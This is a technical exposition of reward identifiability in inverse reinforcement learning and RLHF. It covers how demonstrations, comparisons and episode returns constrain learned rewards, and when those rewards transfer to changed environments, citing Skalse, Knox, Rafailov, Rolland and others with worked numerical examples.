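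The proof works because discount weights can play the same role as probabilities in a lottery. Suppose steps with rewards 1, 4 and −4 could follow one another in any order, with γ = 0.5. Repeating the step worth 1 forever gives a return of 2. A second sequence has the step worth 4 in the first and third positions and the step worth −4 everywhere else. The step worth 4 has a total discounted weight of 1 + ¼ = 1.25 and the step worth −4 has 0.75, so the return is 4 · 1.25 − 4 · 0.75 = 2, the same as for the first sequence. The weight of 1.25 is 5/8 of the total weight of 2, the same proportion as in the lottery. If the better step were worth 10, the second sequence would return 9.5, breaking the tie.

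When γ is at least 0.5, a sequence built from two steps can divide the weight between them in any proportion, so ties like this determine the relative size of every reward. When γ is smaller, the first position outweighs all later ones together, so some splits are impossible. Skalse and Abate do not know whether the theorem fails in that case.

There is no contradiction, because Theorem 3.10 covers only fragments that can occur. In the safe/risky environment, the agent gambles once and the task ends, so no possible trajectory contains two wins and a loss. Skalse and Abate note that in a tree-shaped environment, where every path ends in a state with no further reward, the theorem's conclusion can fail if the ranking covers only possible trajectories. They prefer to consider all sequences because a reward function that relies on the structure of one environment would not produce the same behaviour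 in another. But the theorem helps a learner only if people can judge behaviour that never happens.

Skalse and Abate aimed to show that reward functions cannot express ordinary aversion to risk. For example, a person may prefer a guaranteed return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. The theorem rules out capturing this preference with a new reward function whose return is a curved function of the old return across all sequences. Such a person also violates the assumption in Theorem 3.12 that people rank lotteries by expected return.

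### Comparisons by real people

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) typically fits a reward function to people's comparisons and trains a policy on it. The favourable results for noisy comparisons depend on the exact form of the noise. Suppose a labeller, like the epsilon-greedy demonstrator, picks the worse outcome in 5% of comparisons, however large the difference in reward. If the learner assumes Boltzmann noise and sees each pair of the three outcomes (losing, safe and winning) equally often, the best fit places safe halfway between losing and winning. The learned reward function then makes safe and risky equally good, whether winning is actually worth 4 or 10.

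As with demonstrations, the learner needs enough data to observe rare mistakes. But preference datasets typically contain only one comparison of each pair of responses, as *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) points out. A learner can combine answers about similar pairs, but its estimate of each difference then depends on which pairs it treats as similar.

The length of the clips also affects what the learner can infer. Theorem 3.8 relies on comparing a step with an empty fragment, but RLHF studies usually show clips of equal length. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) shows that, with equal lengths, adding a constant to every reward changes both returns equally and leaves the answers unchanged. In a task that can end, the learner may therefore infer a reward that leads the agent to delay the end. Clips that continue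 past the end of an episode can determine the constant, because the reward there is 0 by definition.

Even in a deterministic environment, noiseless comparisons of short clips can fail to identify the best policy. In an environment based on one by Knox and colleagues, an agent can leave directly for a reward of −10 or take a two-step detour. The detour is better if each of its steps gives a reward of −4, and leaving directly is better if each gives −6. One-step clips are ranked the same way in both cases, but comparing the whole detour with the direct exit would distinguish them.

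Knox et al. also question whether people judge clips by return. Under a return model, a labeller tends to prefer buying a winning lottery ticket to not buying one, even if buying tickets is a bad decision. They propose that people instead judge by regret, which is how far a clip's choices fall short of optimal ones. It is the sum of −A⋆(s, a) over the clip's steps. In the safe/risky example, safe has regret 0 and risky has regret 1, whether the agent wins or loses. A labeller with β = 1 then prefers safe to a risky clip in which the agent wins with probability 0.731, compared with 0.047 under the return model.

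Choices based on regret identify the optimal policies even without noise, because clips with only optimal actions have zero regret and rank above all others. For example, if winning is worth 10, both outcomes of the gamble rank above safe. With Boltzmann noise, such choices determine the optimal advantages, so they identify the reward up to potential shaping and S'-redistribution, just as a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator does.

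To test the two models, Knox and colleagues taught people the rules and rewards of a delivery game and collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 of them. On comparisons held out from fitting, the regret model had an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for the return model and 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model typically gave people's actual answers a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for the return model and 50% for guessing. The regret model fit better, but neither model predicted individual answers well. Rewards learned with the regret model also led to near-optimal behaviour more often when they were learned from about 18 to 90 comparisons. With about 180 or more, the rewards learned with either model always did. Nothing in the game was random, so the experiment did not test how people judge lucky outcomes.

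Confusing the two models can be harmless. A learner that assumes return when people judge by regret will take the optimal advantage for the reward. But

A⋆(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S') + γV⋆(S')] − V⋆(s),

which is the true reward after shaping with Φ = V⋆ and averaging over next states. It ranks all policies correctly in the same environment. With clips of equal length, however, the learner recovers it only up to an added constant, which again matters if episodes vary in length.

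### Comparisons of language-model responses

When companies train language models this way, the prompt is the starting state and the response is a single action. Labellers only compare responses to the same prompt, so the potential need not have the same value k at every starting state, and each prompt has its own unknown constant. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) defines two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a function f(x) of the prompt x. For example, rewards of 1 and 4 for two responses to the same prompt are equivalent to rewards of 101 and 104.

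Shifting the reward by an amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the comparisons nor the optimal policy, even when training penalises the model for drifting from its initial version. With this penalty, the optimal probability of a response is proportional to its initial probability times an exponential of its reward, so the shift cancels as it does for an MCE policy. Rafailov and colleagues use this freedom to train a model directly on comparisons without fitting a separate reward function. The shift also changes every model's expected reward by the same amount, so it does not affect which model is better overall. However, it means that the learned reward cannot be used to identify prompts where even the best response is bad.

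Losing the size of the differences is more serious, because a model's overall quality is an average over prompts, just as the value of the gamble is an average over outcomes. Whitfill and Slocum give an example with three prompts. One model corrects a dangerous medical error on the first prompt, which is worth 100, and another makes stylistic improvements worth 0.2 on each of the other two. The second model wins on two of the three prompts, but the first is far better on average. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm that sees only which response is better can always choose the best available model.

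This result concerns noiseless labels, so it is consistent with Theorem 3.9, in which the frequency of mistakes reveals the size of each difference. Whitfill and Slocum doubt that these frequencies measure importance. People would almost always prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the two frequencies would be nearly the same.

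They propose asking labellers how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. The answer gives the difference in reward directly, without relying on noise, and leaves only the shift for each prompt undetermined. Five labellers gave more than 25,000 of these judgements, and reported that each judgement took about 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on choices. This shows that the amounts contain consistent information that the choices did not supply, although training on amounts gives a model an advantage on this test. Models trained on the amounts also did better on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of response quality. The labellers never had to pay, so it is uncertain how closely their stated amounts match what the improvements are worth to them.

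## Using the reward in a changed environment

People often learn a reward function in one environment to use it in another. A robot may learn from demonstrations in a simulator and then work in a real building. Economists do something similar when they predict the effects of a policy that nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an example from Denmark. The country has long taxed new cars heavily, so past data could not show what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) inferred people's preferences from their car ownership and trading under the existing tax, then simulated other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher fuel tax could make most citizens better off while raising revenue and cutting emissions.

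Predictions about a changed environment need a reward function that is right under conditions the data do not cover. If the new environment consists mostly of states that the agent could not reach in training, the learned rewards for those states depend on how the algorithm assigns rewards where it has no data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* shows that much smaller changes to the environment can cause the same problem.

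### Changed transition probabilities

Let τ₁ be the transition probabilities in training and τ₂ those in the new environment. Choose any number L(s, a) for each state and action. By Theorem 4.2, every reward function R₁ has an S'-redistribution R₂ under τ₁ such that

E[R₂(s, a, S')] = L(s, a) under τ₂

for every s and a where τ₁(s, a) and τ₂(s, a) differ. Demonstrations cannot distinguish R₁ from R₂, because S'-redistribution leaves Q-functions and the policies computed from them unchanged. Yet in the new environment, R₂ can give the affected actions any expected rewards at all.

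To prove this, take one state and action whose transition probabilities change. Write the rewards for the possible next states as a vector, r₁ for the old rewards and r₂ for the new ones. Then r₂ has to satisfy two linear equations:

τ₁ · r₂ = τ₁ · r₁ and τ₂ · r₂ = L(s, a).

The two equations could conflict only if one probability vector were a multiple of the other. But the entries of each vector add up to 1, so the multiple would have to be 1 and the vectors would be equal. Since they differ, a solution exists. Each state and action has its own rewards, so we can solve each pair of equations separately.

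In the safe/risky example, suppose the probability of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.6. A gamble with rewards x and −x is then worth 0.6x − 0.4x = 0.2x. Under the true reward function, x is 4 and the gamble is worth 0.8, so safe is still better at 1. A learner that settled on x = 10, which fits the demonstrations equally well, values the gamble at 2 and chooses risky. Setting x = 5L gives the gamble any value L. If the probability rises only to 0.51, this takes x = 50L, so a smaller change causes the same error only if the learned stakes are larger.

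### How large the error can be

The link between the size of the change and the size of the stakes gives a simple limit on the damage. Let D be the learned reward minus the true reward. If the two differ by S'-redistribution, the expected value of D is 0 in training. In the new environment it is therefore

Σ [τ₂(s' | s, a) − τ₁(s' | s, a)] · D(s, a, s'),

summed over next states s'. Its size is at most the total change in probabilities times the largest difference in reward. In the example, both outcomes change in probability by 0.1, for a total of 0.2, and the rewards differ by at most 10 − 4 = 6. The limit is 0.2 · 6 = 1.2, which is exactly the error, 2 − 0.8. Errors of this size at every step could add up to 1.2/(1 − γ), or 12 if γ = 0.9.

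A small change therefore does little harm if the true and learned rewards are both moderate in size. If both lie between −10 and 10, a total change of 0.01 alters the expected reward of an action by at most 0.2. But we cannot tell from demonstrations whether the true rewards are moderate, so we have to learn this from another source.

Skalse et al. prove that if rewards are unbounded and a data source is unaffected by S'-redistribution, then after any change in the transition probabilities, even in a single state, some reward functions that fit the same data have different optimal policies (Theorem 52). Theorem 53 strengthens this using the distance between reward functions that runs from 0 to 1. Every class of indistinguishable reward functions contains pairs whose distance in the new environment is 1 or arbitrarily close to it, so they rank policies in nearly opposite ways. This distance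 ignores the overall scale of the rewards, so large enough reward differences in one changed state can outweigh everything else. Because the result holds for every class, assumptions about the true reward function do not help unless the learner also restricts itself to reward functions that satisfy them.

Skalse illustrates this with a slippery grid. An agent that tries to move right lands in the cell to the right, the cell to the upper right or the cell to the lower right, each with probability 1/3. The other three directions work the same way, and the grid wraps around at the edges. In the new environment, the agent always moves exactly as intended. These two reward functions agree on the slippery grid but are opposites on the new one:

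| Where the agent lands | Reward under R₁ | Reward under R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | −1 |
| Upper right or lower right | 1 | 2 |
| Directly up or down | 0 | 0 |
| Left | −1 | 1 |
| Upper left or lower left | −1 | −2 |

On the slippery grid, trying to move right has an expected reward of 1 under R₁ and (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 under R₂. Under both, the expected reward is −1 for trying to move left and 0 for trying to move up or down. Without slipping, R₁ rewards moving right and R₂ rewards moving left.

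Theorems 54 and 55 give parallel results for a changed discount rate. They apply to data sources unaffected by potential shaping, in any environment where the agent's actions affect the next state in at least one state. As when a learner assumes the wrong discount rate, the problem arises because shaping terms that cancel at one rate do not cancel at another. Suppose an agent can go from s0 to s2 directly or through s1, and the direct route is better by 1 under the true reward. A learned reward function that gives s1 a potential of −40 fits the data at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0.95 it makes the route through s1 look better by 1.

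### Rewards that ignore the next state

Skalse and colleagues point out that Theorem 4.2 depends on rewards that can vary with the next state. With rewards of the form R(s, a), S'-redistribution is impossible, so a Q-function determines the reward exactly. Any task can take this form if we add states that record what happened, but a learner may have no data about those states. Without the added states, using R(s, a) means assuming that an action's outcome does not affect its reward.

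Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the main result of Cao, Cohen and Szpruch for rewards of this form and MCE demonstrators. Take any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and any function v of states. Exactly one reward function makes π the MCE policy and v its value, including the bonuses for randomness:

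R(s, a) = (1/β) · log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(S')].

Demonstrations determine the policy π but not the value function v, so v can take any value at each state. Replacing v with v − Φ adds γE[Φ(S')] − Φ(s) to the reward, which is potential shaping averaged over next states.

In Appendix E of the 2023 paper, Skalse et al. missed most of this freedom. They considered S'-redistribution and potential shaping separately, and concluded that if the reward must keep the form R(s, a), redistribution cannot change it and shaping is possible only when the added term does not depend on the next state, as with a constant potential. Skalse later corrected this. Shaping can introduce a dependence on the next state, but redistribution can then average it away, so the two combined keep the form R(s, a) for any potential.

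The average uses the training probabilities, so the original problem survives. Suppose the agent pays 4 to gamble. If it loses, the task ends. If it wins, it moves to a new state w, where the next step pays 8.89 and ends the task. With γ = 0.9, winning returns −4 + 0.9 · 8.89 = 4 and losing returns −4, as before, but no reward depends on the next state. Now give w a potential of X. Averaged shaping adds 0.9 · 0.5 · X = 0.45X to the reward for playing risky and subtracts X from the reward in w. When the probability of winning is 0.5, these changes cancel. When it is 0.6, the value of risky changes by

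0.45X − 0.9 · 0.6 · X = −0.09X.

With X = −10, the learner values risky at 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7 and wrongly prefers it to safe.

### Data that carry over

Returns and Boltzmann comparisons do not have this problem. For reachable transitions, they leave the reward ambiguous up to potential shaping at most, and potential shaping does not change the ranking of policies, whatever the transition probabilities are. In the example, the learner can tell from the scores for whole episodes that the gamble's two outcomes are worth 4 and −4, so it can work out the gamble's value at any odds.

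This guarantee requires that every transition the agent can make in the new environment was also possible in training. If playing safe sometimes leads to s2 only in the new environment, no training episode shows the reward for that transition. The discount rate must also stay the same, because full-trajectory data cannot rule out the shaping in the detour example. Boltzmann comparisons of fragments remove this second requirement because they determine the reward for each possible step.

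The guarantee also assumes that people judge trajectories by return. If they judge by regret, as Knox and colleagues propose, their comparisons have the same ambiguity as Boltzmann-rational demonstrations. Suppose a learner uses the optimal advantages, 0 for safe and −1 for risky, as its reward function. It chooses correctly at the original odds. If the probability of winning rises to 0.7, the gamble is worth 0.7 · 4 − 0.3 · 4 = 1.6, but the learner still chooses the safe option.

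### Combining data sources

Theorem 4.1 formally states the earlier result that combining two data sources leaves less ambiguity about the reward than either source does alone, if each lacks different information. Q-values and episode returns are such a pair, since Q-values show when the agent receives reward and returns show how that reward depends on chance.

Together they determine the reward for every reachable transition. The returns leave only potential shaping there, and the Q-values require that the shaping does not change any expected reward, so

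Φ(s) = γE[Φ(S')]

for every reachable state and every action. The size of Φ in any of these states is then at most γ times its largest size, which is possible only if Φ is 0 in all of them.

In practice, people rarely know Q-values, and Boltzmann-rational demonstrations can't replace them. With unlimited data and correct models, these demonstrations add no information to episode returns, because every change to the reward that preserves the returns also preserves the demonstrations. Skalse and colleagues note that most data sources have similar ambiguity within a single environment.

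Economists often add an assumption instead. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) traces the classical version to Magnac and Thesmar (2002), who take the reward for one "anchor" action in each state as known. For rewards of the form R(s, a), this works by the same argument, because averaged shaping must leave the anchor's reward unchanged, which again forces Φ to be 0. The recovered reward is only as accurate as the assumed anchor rewards.

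### Demonstrations from several environments

Another remedy is to watch demonstrators with the same reward function in different environments. In the safe/risky example, suppose one Boltzmann-rational demonstrator faces a 0.5 chance of winning and another faces 0.6. The first demonstrator's choices show that safe is better by 1, and the second's show that it is better by 0.2. Subtracting gives

0.1 · (reward for winning − reward for losing) = 0.8,

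so the two rewards differ by 8. Only a constant added to all three rewards remains unknown, and the learner can predict the best action at any odds. A gamble with three outcomes would require three environments with linearly independent probabilities.

For rewards of the form R(s, a) and two MCE demonstrators, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch gave a condition under which the learner can identify the reward up to a constant, but it is hard to check. Rolland and colleagues found an equivalent condition on the rank of a matrix. Each environment gives an expression for the same reward in terms of its own unknown value function. Setting the two expressions equal gives one linear equation for every state and action, with two unknowns per state. Adding a constant to the reward never changes either policy in their setting, so the equations never have a unique solution. The learner can identify the reward up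 to a constant exactly when the matrix of coefficients has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states.

If the environments differ only in their discount rates, the condition is that only constant functions of the next state have the same expected value for every action. Under the same condition, a single demonstrator is enough to identify the reward up to a constant if the reward depends only on the state.

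Rolland and colleagues tested the rank condition on 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and 5 actions. The condition held every time, with a rank of 2 · 18 − 1 = 35. It also held in a 100-state grid where the probability of a random move was 0.4 for one demonstrator and 0.2 for the other, and there they recovered the reward up to a constant.

The condition always fails if part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. A bonus for sunny days adds the same amount to every policy's return, so no number of demonstrators can reveal it. The bonus is harmless in any new environment where the agent still cannot affect the weather. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a weaker condition for transfer to a particular new environment, namely that a demonstrator there would provide no further information about the reward.

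They tested this in a 400-state grid where random wind pushes the agent. Four demonstrators facing different wind patterns were enough for the learned reward to produce the optimal policy under a new pattern, although the reward remained ambiguous. In a model of a firm's investments, also with 400 states, the rank was 552 instead of the required 799, but the weaker condition held for a new environment with much larger random shocks. They could identify the reward exactly when they assumed it was a weighted sum of three known quantities.

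These conditions assume that the learner knows each demonstrator's policy exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that with finite data, a learned reward may transfer poorly even when the rank test is passed. In its example, the true reward is 1 in one of two states and 0 in the other. Actions have no effect in the first training environment. In the second, one action in one state slightly changes the transition probabilities. The rank condition holds however small this change is, but both demonstrators act almost at random, so the true reward multiplied by −1 fits their behaviour almost perfectly. In a new environment where actions matter more, a policy trained on that reversed reward falls about 4.81 short of the best possible value. With the example's discount factor of 0.9, a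 reward of 1 at every step has a discounted total of 10.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with an angle. Each environment has a set of changes to the reward that its demonstrator cannot reveal, and these changes form a linear subspace. Any two of these subspaces share the constants. The second principal angle, θ, measures how close they come to sharing another direction, and it is above 0 exactly when the rank condition holds. If both demonstrators are within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, then the policy trained on that reward is within

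ε̂ / [ησ sin²(θ/2)]

of optimal under the true reward, whatever the new transition probabilities are. The constants η and σ depend on the problem. The result requires a common discount rate, bounded rewards, demonstrators who give every action a positive probability, and a minimum frequency of visits to every state. For small angles, halving θ makes the bound about four times as large. The bound can also be very loose. For MCE demonstrators with four actions and γ = 0.9, it contains a factor of 4¹², or about 17 million.

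They also prove that a reward learned from a single demonstrator transfers approximately to sufficiently similar environments if the possible rewards are bounded. This agrees with the simple limit above and does not contradict Theorem 53, which allows arbitrarily large rewards and ignores their scale.

In the paper's experiments, two demonstrators moved through a grid, one with a north wind and the other with an east wind. The wind pushed them with a probability between 0.01 and 1, and each demonstrator gave between 1,000 and 1 million demonstrations. Stronger wind made the two environments more different and increased the angle. The learned reward also worked better with stronger wind when tested in two new environments, one with a south wind and one with no wind but rearranged controls.
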